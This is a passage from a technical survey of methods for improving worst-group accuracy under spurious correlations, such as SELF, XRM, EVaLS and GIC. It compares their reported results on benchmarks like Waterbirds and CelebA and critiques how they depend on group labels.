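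### SELF: selecting before labelling

Class-balanced retraining uses the whole held-out set and needs a label for every example in it. LaBonte and colleagues' main method, selective last-layer finetuning or SELF, uses a small part. Let $f$ and $g$ be two sources of predictions, $X$ the held-out set and $c$ a cost that measures how far two outputs differ. SELF selects

$$D=\operatorname*{argmax}_{S\subseteq X,\ |S|=n}\ \sum_{x\in S}c\big(f(x),g(x)\big),$$

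which means ranking the held-out examples by cost and taking the top $n$. It then adjusts the last layer of the fully trained network on $D$, drawing equally from each class. It starts from the existing weights, because a layer fitted from scratch would overfit so few examples.

The four variants differ in what they compare:

- Misclassification compares the fully trained network with the true label, using cross-entropy as the cost.
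- Early-stop misclassification does the same with a network saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training.
- Dropout disagreement compares the fully trained network with a copy of itself in which a random 50%, 70% or 90% of the last layer's inputs are switched off.
- Early-stop disagreement compares the fully trained network with an early-stopped one.

Both disagreement variants use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the cost. For two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

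$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $p$ come from the fully trained network and $q$ from the early-stopped one:

| Image | Fully trained: "waterbird" | Early-stopped: "waterbird" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
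| Landbird on land | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Another waterbird on land | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The second image ranks high although both networks classify it correctly, so networks can disagree in this sense even when they predict the same class. The last image is a minority example that both networks confidently misclassify, and it ranks at the bottom.

No column in this table depends on the true label. The misclassification variants need labels for the whole held-out set before selecting any examples, whereas disagreement can rank unlabelled examples, so labels are requested only for the top $n$. LaBonte and colleagues tried $n=20$, 100 and 500, and reported requesting labels for less than 3% of the held-out set. That figure fits the four benchmarks combined, since 500 labels from each would cover 2.7% of their 74,355 held-out examples. Waterbirds has only 600 held-out examples, so even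 20 labels cover 3.3% of them.

### Results on four datasets

LaBonte and colleagues report worst-group accuracy as the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Their CivilComments scores are for the merged identity groups, so they are not comparable with Kirichenko and colleagues' results.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ordinary training | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
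| Last-layer retraining, no balancing | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 57.6 ± 4.2 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
| SELF, early-stop misclassification | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
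| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

Early-stop disagreement is the most consistent selection rule and comes within about 3 points of deep feature reweighting on every dataset. Selecting by misclassification works as well or slightly better on MultiNLI, but far worse on CivilComments.

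These gains are hard to credit to finding minority examples, because choosing examples at random gives about four fifths of the average improvement. Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced ordinary training scores 69.9%, random selection 79.2% and early-stop disagreement 81.7%. On CivilComments, random selection scores 80.5%, slightly above the 79.1% for disagreement.

A likely reason is that SELF balances the classes when it adjusts the last layer, which also changes the mix of groups. The next table shows how class balancing would change a random selection, calculated from the validation-set counts. LaBonte and colleagues count both minority groups on Waterbirds as worst groups. On the other datasets, the worst groups are blond men, toxic comments that mention an identity, and non-contradictory sentence pairs that contain a negation word.

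| Share of worst-group examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the held-out data | 50% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| After balancing the classes | 50% | 3.0% | 29% | 1.7% |
| If all groups were equal | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, class balancing alone gives the worst groups at least an equal share, and random selection comes within 1.3 points of deep feature reweighting. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the worst groups remain scarce after class balancing, and random selection trails by 6 to 7 points. The random baseline therefore shows that Waterbirds and CivilComments are poor tests of whether a method can find minority examples, not that those examples are unimportant.

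On the remaining two datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, early-stop disagreement beat random selection by 3.7 and 5.7 points. The CelebA difference is well within the noise of three runs. A random 500 photographs would include only four or five blond men, which may be why the results vary so much. On MultiNLI, SELF's starting network scored 67.4%. (The 69.2% in the table is for a network also trained on the held-out data.) Random selection lowered the score to 65.0%, while disagreement raised it to 70.7%, so a little over half of the 5.7-point gap is an improvement on the starting network.

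### What the selected sets contained

LaBonte and colleagues also counted the worst-group examples in each selected set, before any class balancing:

| Share of selected set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

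They present these counts as the first evidence that disagreement between models picks out worst-group examples more often than chance. Early-stop disagreement has a real but modest effect, with an enrichment of about 1.3 on Waterbirds, a little over 2 on CelebA and MultiNLI, and 3.7 on CivilComments. Recall is low because the sets are small. On CelebA, the set has at most 500 photographs, and 2% of them show blond men. That is at most about ten of the 91 blond men in the held-out half, or about 11%. Selecting misclassified photographs is far more precise, with an enrichment of about 27.

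On CivilComments, these networks do worst on toxic comments that mention an identity. But those comments fit the correlation between identity and toxicity, so they are not a minority group in the sense of examples where the shortcut fails. The counts in the CivilComments column therefore measure how well a rule finds comments the network gets wrong, not how well it finds exceptions to the shortcut.

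A larger share of worst-group examples did not reliably bring higher accuracy. On CelebA, accuracy stayed between 82% and 85% as the share rose from 2% to 25%. On CivilComments, it was 79% at shares of 13% and 24%, 68% at 37%, and 64% at 51%. Some of the accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues list beside the shares differ from their main results, by as much as 9 points for dropout disagreement on CivilComments, so it is safest to compare them only with each other.

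In a more controlled experiment, LaBonte and colleagues varied only the number of worst-group examples in the retraining set and kept its size constant. They started with groups of equal size and replaced some worst-group examples with examples from other groups in the same class.

| Worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
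| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

Minority examples clearly matter on Waterbirds and CelebA when nothing else changes, but they make about a point of difference on the two text datasets. A method can therefore succeed by finding minority examples, but the SELF results don't show that this is why disagreement works.

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the particular examples matter as well as their groups. The Just Train Twice swap test is evidence against this, since random images from the same groups did almost as well. They suggest that misclassification picks the hardest or noisiest examples, whereas disagreement picks the most uncertain ones. Testing this would require comparing the selection rules with the group shares held equal, which they leave to future work.

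### When worst-group accuracy falls during training

Early-stop misclassification, like Just Train Twice, assumes that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, in which case worst-group accuracy rises during training. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues instead saw worst-group accuracy fall as training continued. The early network may then rely on the shortcut less than the final one does, and its mistakes are no longer a good way to find examples where the shortcut fails. Comparing the two networks can still work because it depends on how much their reliance on the shortcut differs, not on which relies on it more.

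This explanation is incomplete, since both misclassification sets on CivilComments contained plenty of worst-group comments. The other difficulty is that selecting the 500 comments with the highest cross-entropy out of 22,590 picks those to whose labels the network assigns the lowest probability, and these include mislabeled comments as well as hard ones. Loss-based reweighting of the last layer runs the same risk when labels are noisy. After fine-tuning, the network classified only 0.4% of the misclassification set correctly, compared with 58% of the early-stop disagreement set and 91% of the random set.

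LaBonte and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the misclassified examples can't be fitted without changing the features. On CelebA the figure was 25%, yet a linear layer with 2,048 inputs can normally fit any labelling of 500 images. The poor fit may be due as much to the short fine-tuning (250 steps for images) as to the features. Hyperparameter tuning may also have favoured settings that barely changed the weights, since fitting such unusual examples would make the network worse on others.

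A gentler use of the same signal avoids selecting only extreme cases. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retrain the last layer on all the held-out examples, with weights

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the fully trained network gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour mistakes. At $\gamma=4.4$, an example with $\hat p_i=0.1$ gets about 50 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p_i=0.99$, and the ratio can never exceed 81. On Waterbirds this gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. The method needs no early stopping, because a network that has fitted its whole training set still makes mistakes on held-out minority examples. It does need group labels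 for tuning.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, traced the falling accuracy to upsampling, which LaBonte and colleagues had used to train their earlier networks. Upsampling draws equally from each class by repeating examples from the smaller ones. On CivilComments, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to 1, so training uses each toxic comment 7.85 times as often as each non-toxic one. The researchers believe that the network overfits the rare group within the rare class, whose few examples are each repeated many times. Discarding examples from the larger class until the classes were equal prevented the drop on CelebA and CivilComments, but it hurt performance on Waterbirds by removing many of the scarce landbirds on water.

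Misclassification therefore did poorly on CivilComments partly because the starting networks had been trained in a harmful way. With a better starting network, disagreement might not win by 16 points. It still has a practical advantage, since someone without group labels would struggle to tell whether worst-group accuracy was rising or falling.

### A theorem about disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues prove a result in a simplified model that explains why the direction need not matter. Each network's output is a weighted sum,

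$$\hat f(x)=\alpha\,\phi_{\mathrm{core}}(x)+\beta\,\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}(x)+\sum_k\phi^k_{\mathrm{junk}}(x),$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{core}}$ is the core feature, $\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}$ the spurious one, and the junk features are everything else. There are two classes, $-1$ and $1$, and the label is the sign of $\phi_{\mathrm{core}}$. On a majority example $\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}$ has the same sign as the label, and on a minority example it has the opposite sign. The probability of class 1 is $(b\hat f(x)+1)/2$, for a positive constant $b$.

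The proof assumes that the fully trained network and the regularised one (early-stopped, say) have the same features and differ only in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also assumes that $\alpha+\beta$ is the same for both, so any weight that one network takes off the spurious feature goes onto the core feature. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their values of $\beta$. The difference between their values of $\alpha$ is then $-\Delta$, and the gap between their probabilities is

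$$\frac{b}{2}\,|\Delta|\,\big|\phi_{\mathrm{core}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}(x)\big|.$$

For two classes this gap is the total variation distance, another measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Now take one minority and one majority example with the same label, the same junk features, and features of equal size: $|\phi_{\mathrm{core}}|=c$ and $|\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}|=d$. On the minority example the two features have opposite signs, so the last factor is $c+d$. On the majority example it is $|c-d|$. Subtracting gives

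$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{min}}-\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{maj}}=b\,|\Delta|\min(c,d)>0.$$

For instance, with $b=1$, $c=1$, $d=0.8$ and no junk features, compare a network that has $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ with one that has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. On a majority example with label 1, they assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 to the correct class. On the matching minority example, they assign 0.55 and 0.82. Moving weight between the features changes the predicted probability only a little when both features support the same class, but a lot when they support opposite classes. The result depends only on $|\Delta|$, so it doesn't matter which network relies more on the shortcut, but the advantage disappears if both rely on it equally.

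The argument depends heavily on the assumption about $\alpha+\beta$. If the early-stopped network were instead a less confident version of the final one, with every weight halved, then without junk features the gap would be proportional to $\alpha c+\beta d$ on the majority example and $|\alpha c-\beta d|$ on the minority one, so disagreement would be higher on the majority. LaBonte and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that early stopping hardly changes ordinary test accuracy. But halving all the weights wouldn't change accuracy either, so this evidence can't rule that case out.

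The theorem also compares only matched pairs. A majority example with a weak core feature and a strong spurious one can produce more disagreement than a typical minority example, and there are many more majority examples. The result therefore gives no bound on precision or recall, and it doesn't establish that training on the selected examples improves worst-group accuracy. The theorem assumes that labels contain no errors, so it excludes mislabelled minority examples. It also doesn't cover KL divergence, which SELF uses in practice to measure disagreement. When LaBonte and colleagues replaced KL divergence with total variation distance, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI, with smaller drops on the other two datasets.

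### Group labels for choosing the settings

SELF selects examples and trains without group annotations, but LaBonte and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They kept half of the validation set, with its group labels, and picked the combination of selection size, learning rate and early-stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on that half. For early-stop disagreement, they chose among 27 combinations.

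This search also needs ordinary labels that the 3% figure leaves out. Each early-stopped network disagrees with the final one on different examples, so trying three stopping points means labelling up to 500 examples for each. On CelebA, that could reach 15% of the held-out set.

LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF still performed well with only 1% of the group-labelled examples, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. Six images are too few to measure accuracy meaningfully for each of four groups, and a random 99 from CelebA would contain about one blond man. It seems more likely that reasonable settings all work about equally well on these two datasets, particularly on Waterbirds, where every version of SELF scored between 91% and 93%.

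The tuning may still account for some of the gains, including those from random selection. On CelebA, random SELF scored 80.2% and class-balanced last-layer retraining scored 73.7%, although both use the same kind of data and class-balanced retraining uses far more of it. Unlike class-balanced retraining, random SELF starts from the existing weights, and its settings were chosen using group labels. LaBonte and colleagues did not test these two differences separately.

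## 2023–2026: confident mistakes, and methods that need no group labels even for tuning

Just Train Twice trains without group labels but still needs them for tuning. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) object that needing group-labelled validation data defeats the purpose of inferring groups, since anyone who has such data could refit the last layer on it. On Waterbirds, they found that groups inferred from a first model's errors led to 79% worst-group accuracy at the best stopping point, but 68% without early stopping.

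### How XRM flags examples

Their alternative is cross-risk minimisation, or XRM:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves, and assign one half to each of two identical networks, the twins.
2. At each step, update each twin on its own half, giving the classes equal weight.
3. Run each twin on the half it doesn't train on. These are the held-out predictions.
4. Replace an example's label with its held-out prediction, with a probability that rises with the confidence of the prediction.
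5. Do this for ten combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the pair of twins with the most changed labels at the end of training.
6. Flag every training or validation example for which either twin's prediction differs from the original label.

The held-out predictions are meant to get around memorisation. A network trained on an image of a waterbird on land may memorise it and classify it correctly, which hides the shortcut's failure. The other twin has never trained on that image, so its prediction can reveal the failure.

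If $p$ is the highest class probability in the held-out prediction and $n$ is the number of classes, the probability of replacing the label in step 4 is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Suppose a twin gives "landbird" a probability of $p=0.9$ for a waterbird on land. With two classes, the label flips with probability $2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.8$. The flip probability would be 0.2 at $p=0.6$ and zero at $p=0.5$. With three classes, as in MultiNLI, $p=0.9$ gives 0.85. Subtracting $1/n$ means few labels flip at the start of training, when the twins' predictions are near chance. If the held-out prediction matches the label, the label stays the same.

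Flipping labels deliberately makes the twins worse at the task, since ideally they end up right on every majority example and wrong on every minority one. An ordinary network gets about 62% of the worst group right on Waterbirds, so using its mistakes to find that group would miss more than half of the images. Those images would be grouped with the majority, and group DRO would then have trouble separating the bird from the background. Under XRM, once one twin's prediction has changed the label of a waterbird on land to "landbird", the other twin trains on a label that matches the background. It then relies more on the background, so its own held-out mistakes become more confident and flip more labels, which Pezeshki and colleagues call an echo chamber.

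This is also why they choose settings by the number of flips, which requires only class labels. But more flips are better only if the shortcut causes them. Twins that always predicted the same class would also flip many labels, so Pezeshki and colleagues discard runs in which the twins misclassify every example of a class. Wrong labels can also cause confident held-out mistakes, and a related method uses those mistakes to find label errors. On Waterbirds, the flips fell almost entirely on the two minority groups and levelled off as training converged. Pezeshki and colleagues show this in plots but don't report precision or recall.

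The short code listing in the paper overwrites the training labels as it flips them, then compares the twins' final predictions with the overwritten labels. A reimplementation that followed the listing would miss many of the examples that the flipping had found.

### Group DRO with XRM's groups

Each combination of class and flag becomes a group. Pezeshki and colleagues trained group DRO on these groups and chose its settings with them, so they used true group labels only to measure final test accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs. In the first column, each class counts as one group.

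| | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift (images) | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG (images) | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

On the four usual benchmarks, XRM's groups come within 2 points of human-annotated groups. Over all seven datasets, XRM averages 78.1% and human-annotated groups 70.1%, but that lead comes entirely from ColorMNIST. Without ColorMNIST, XRM averages 79.5% and human-annotated groups 80.1%.

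The human groups fail on ColorMNIST because they record which of two sources an image came from, not whether its colour agrees with the label. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, so balancing the sources leaves the shortcut intact. At test time the agreement drops to 10%, and so does the accuracy of a model that follows colour. XRM instead separates the images by whether the colour misleads. Its 69.7% accuracy is close to the best possible, since the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. The result shows that a flag can be more useful than human annotation of the wrong attribute, but not that XRM finds groups better than someone who labels the colours.

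In ordinary training, groups affect only the choice of settings, so the results show how well the groups work for tuning. Human-annotated groups raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.0% on MultiNLI and from 67.2% to 74.0% on CivilComments. XRM's inferred groups raised it to 69.1% on MultiNLI but lowered it to 64.7% on CivilComments, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. The inferred groups are therefore less reliable for model selection than the group DRO results suggest.

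XRM's groups also work less well with some other training methods. One method discards examples until all groups are the same size. With XRM's groups, it scored 77.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.1% with human-labeled groups. On CivilComments, it scored 44.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 65.4% from balancing the classes alone.

XRM's lead over its rivals is also smaller than Pezeshki and colleagues suggest. In their table, XRM averages 80.4% on the four usual benchmarks, and bias amplification, the method that gives each training example its own variable, averages 79.8%. Yet they name Just Train Twice, at 58.9%, as the next-best method without group labels. Bias amplification beats XRM by 7 points on CivilComments and trails it by 9 on CelebA.

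The inferred groups don't have to match the ones people would choose in order to help. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Pezeshki and colleagues trained on three styles at a time and tested on the fourth, using a method that aligns features across groups. Accuracy on the hardest style was 77.7% with the true styles as groups, 77.3% with XRM's groups and 71.6% with random groups. Yet for some classes, such as dogs, XRM's split was unrelated to style.

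### When the easier feature is the right one

XRM replaces group labels with the assumption that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues use four versions of the coloured digits to show what happens when this assumption is false. In all four, colour is easier to learn than shape. At test time, the core feature predicts the label as well as it did in training, while the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

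| Core feature | Shape agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label in training | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have statistically identical training data once the sources are pooled, and so do the last two. XRM gains 34 points over ordinary training in the first row and loses 28 in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the pooled data which case applies. Someone has to know that the easy feature is the wrong one, which is a small amount of information about the groups but takes much less work to provide than labels for thousands of examples.

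### EVaLS: retraining and validation sets from one trained model

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) starts from a network that has finished ordinary training. Its method, environment-based validation and loss-based sampling (EVaLS), refits only the last layer. It randomly splits the validation set in half, using one half for refitting and the other for choosing the settings.

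EVaLS takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from the first half. Minority examples are more common among the high-loss examples and majority examples among the low-loss ones, so combining the two should bring the groups closer to balance. SELF's misclassification variant, by contrast, kept only high-loss examples, which are also more likely to have wrong labels.

EVaLS uses the second half in place of a group-labelled validation set. An existing method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), splits this half into two parts so that the relation between the trained model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. For a bird classifier that relies on the background, images whose background suggests the correct class should end up in one part, and images whose background suggests the wrong class in the other. Splitting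 each part by class gives four "environments" for a two-class task. EVaLS then keeps the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

The separation is only partial. On the datasets with a spurious correlation, the minority group's share of a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between that class's two environments. This was enough for tuning to work about as well as it did with true groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

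| | Ordinary training | EVaLS, tuned with group labels | EVaLS, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 3.1 |
| CelebA | 47.4 ± 2.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 85.3 ± 0.4 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 83.5 ± 1.7 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |
| CivilComments | 61.2 ± 3.6 | 68.0 ± 0.5 | not applicable |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 ± 1.9 | 75.1 ± 1.2 | not applicable |

This is the most direct evidence so far of how much group labels help in tuning, because both columns use the same retraining procedure. On the first three datasets, removing the labels changed the mean by less than 1.5 points, although the results on Waterbirds became much more variable.

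Group labels can even hurt if they cover only one of several shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues joined photographs to small pictures that contained two shortcuts, the picture's colour and whether it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. They provided group labels only for the second. Deep feature reweighting, which used these labels for both retraining and tuning, did worst. EVaLS did better when it used them only for tuning, and better still when it didn't use them at all.

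The last two rows of the table show a limit of the method. On CivilComments, the minority share differed by only 0.8 points between the two environments of the rarer class, and on MultiNLI it differed by 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that the attributes defining the groups in these datasets don't predict the label well, so they have little effect on the model's outputs. EVaLS can find groups that the model misclassifies because of a learned shortcut, but not groups that are merely rare. It may also work poorly on small datasets, where few examples remain for refitting the last layer.

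The loss itself must also separate the groups well enough. Ghaznavi and colleagues model the scores within a class as two bell curves, one for the minority and one for the majority, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$. If the minority's scores are more spread out, some choice of the two tails always gives equal numbers from both groups. If the majority's are more spread out, balance requires at least

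$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\mathrm{maj}}-\mu_{\mathrm{min}})^2}{2(s_{\mathrm{maj}}^2-s_{\mathrm{min}}^2)}-\log\frac{s_{\mathrm{maj}}}{s_{\mathrm{min}}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the minority's share of the class. With $s_{\mathrm{maj}}=1.2$ and $s_{\mathrm{min}}=1$, the means must be at least 1.56 apart for a minority of 5%, and 1.97 apart for a minority of 1%. The result shows only that suitable tails exist, and they may differ in size. EVaLS takes the same number of examples from each, so it may not reach the balanced choice.

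### GIC: comparing two datasets

Another way to find a shortcut is to look for a feature that predicts the label less well in a second dataset. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) uses this idea in a method called group inference via data comparison (GIC). In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. In the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the figure is about 22%. The bird itself predicts the label equally well in both sets.

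GIC trains a small classifier on a network's features. Its output $\hat s$ is a guess at the spurious feature, and training minimises

$$H(y,\hat s)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{train}}(y\mid\hat s)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{comp}}(y\mid\hat s)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between $\hat s$ and the class label $y$, so it favours features that predict the label in the training set. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, favours features whose relation to the label differs between the training and comparison sets. With $\gamma=0$, GIC is an ordinary classifier, and the examples it flags are the ones it misclassifies. If the comparison set has no labels, Han and Zou compare the distributions of the network's features instead.

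GIC's recall on minority groups was above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on three. On CelebA, about 92% of its gender errors were photographs of women, typically with short hair, whom it classed as men. These errors put some blond women into the inferred group of blond men, which harms methods that resample that group. The same errors may help a method that trains on blends of images, since blending in a short-haired face breaks the link between blond hair and long hair.

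Han and Zou list GIC among the methods that need no group labels, but their main results use group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop training the final model. They also report what happens without this step. These worst-group accuracies are for GIC with a labelled comparison set and the blending method:

| | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
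| Ordinary training | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| GIC, stopping chosen with group labels | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| GIC, no early stopping | 65.1% | 80.1% | 86.9% | 67.6% |

The last row is the fair comparison with XRM and EVaLS. In that row, GIC loses between 2.5 and 7.1 points but keeps most of its gain over ordinary training.

GIC loses its extra signal when the two datasets have the same mix of groups, because the second term is then zero for every candidate feature. When Han and Zou used a CelebA comparison set with almost the same mix as the training set, GIC still beat ordinary training, but the results varied more between runs. They suggest that chance then determines whether the second term favours the spurious feature or the core one. A larger difference in the mix improved worst-group accuracy. The comparison set also has to be fairly large. On the coloured digits,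 up to 1,000 labelled examples worked clearly worse than 3,000 or more unlabelled ones.

When no second dataset is available, Han and Zou propose building one from the training set by oversampling an ordinary model's mistakes. On the coloured digits, this gave 72.2% worst-group accuracy, the same as using the validation set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the training set alone would have given too small a comparison set, so they first pooled it with the validation set. Worst-group accuracy came within 1 point of the usual result on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA, but these two tests still relied on a second dataset. Building a comparison set from mistakes also relies on the same assumption as the error set, that early mistakes are mostly on minority-group examples.

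### Detectors and selection rules from 2026

Garg and colleagues build the flag into the classifier. They train a network for one to three epochs, then divide each class into an "easy" part that the network classified correctly and a "hard" part that it got wrong. They retrain the network to predict these four categories, such as "easy waterbird" and "hard waterbird". The final answer is the kind of bird in the category it predicts. They call the result a neural classification tree because each category can split again.

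On Waterbirds, the hard categories contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. If the same rates held on the training set, recall would be about 80% and precision at least a third. That recall would be higher than that of Kumar's blur test, at a similar precision. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

Garg and colleagues tune without group labels. They sort validation images by predicted category and use the lowest category accuracy as a substitute for worst-group accuracy. The two measures ranked training checkpoints similarly on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.92, but the correlation was only 0.43 on a dataset where the digit 8 was rare. Ordinary training already reached 93.9% on the worst group there, so the first network had classified many of the 8s correctly and put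 them in the easy category. The tree scored 93.7%, no better than ordinary training. The substitute is therefore least reliable when there is little reliance on a shortcut to correct, but someone without group labels wouldn't know when this is the case.

Kumar avoids the tuning problem by leaving almost nothing to tune. The blur test works on a fully trained network, so there is no stopping point to choose, and the blur has a fixed width of about a tenth of the image. In the single Waterbirds run, the test flagged about twice as many images as there were minority images. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% for waterbirds on land, but only from 77.8% to 81.0% for landbirds on water, compared with 89.7% when Kumar used the true groups. Kumar tried only one blur width, so we don't know how much the width matters. Blurring might also erase a shortcut that consists of fine detail, and the test would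 then flag the wrong images.

Other recent work uses more group information. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that people usually choose between saved versions of a network too early, because a version with poor worst-group accuracy may still have good features that show only after refitting its last layer. ProME therefore refits the last layer of every saved version on group-balanced validation data and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy afterwards. It reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments.

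ProME needs no group labels on the training set, but it uses them on the validation set to track the saved versions, fit their last layers, set the regularisation strength and choose the final network. It also ranks the refitted networks on the same examples it used to refit them, which could favour one that has overfitted.

During training, ProME infers groups by measuring how much closer each example's features are to its own class's average than to the other class's, then splitting the data at the median. This always flags half of the data, so enrichment can't exceed 2, and precision on Waterbirds can't exceed 10%. Wang and colleagues report that examples that conflict with the shortcut made up 68% of the low half and 1% of the high half. About a third of all examples in their dataset must therefore conflict, so it can't be the standard Waterbirds training set.

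Their comparison suggests that these inferred groups contributed little to the final accuracy. Inferring them from the network being trained gave 78.9% before refitting, compared with 69.0% when a separate, fixed network supplied them. After refitting with true group labels, the scores were 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively. Once group labels are available for the last layer, how well a method infers groups earlier may hardly matter.

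### Group information in the make-up of the validation set

A validation set can carry group information even if none of its examples has a group label. Several benchmarks have a validation set with a very different mix of groups from the training set, and creating that mix required knowing the groups.

| | Minority share, training | Minority share, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 50% |
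| CelebA (blond men) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Coloured digits, Han and Zou | 20% | 50% |
| Coloured digits, Garg and colleagues | 0.5% | about 80% |
| Coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues | 15% | 15% |

This helps every method that tunes or refits on the validation set, and it helps GIC most directly because GIC uses the difference in the mix as its signal. On Waterbirds, EVaLS also refits its last layer on data that is half minority-group images, so even a random selection would remove most of the correlation.

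CelebA is a fairer test, because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. XRM, EVaLS, GIC and the classification tree all scored between 85% and 89% on it without group labels at any stage, close to group DRO with true groups. A balanced validation set therefore can't explain all of their success. But CelebA's validation set is large enough to include 182 blond men, and many real datasets would have only a handful of minority-group examples.

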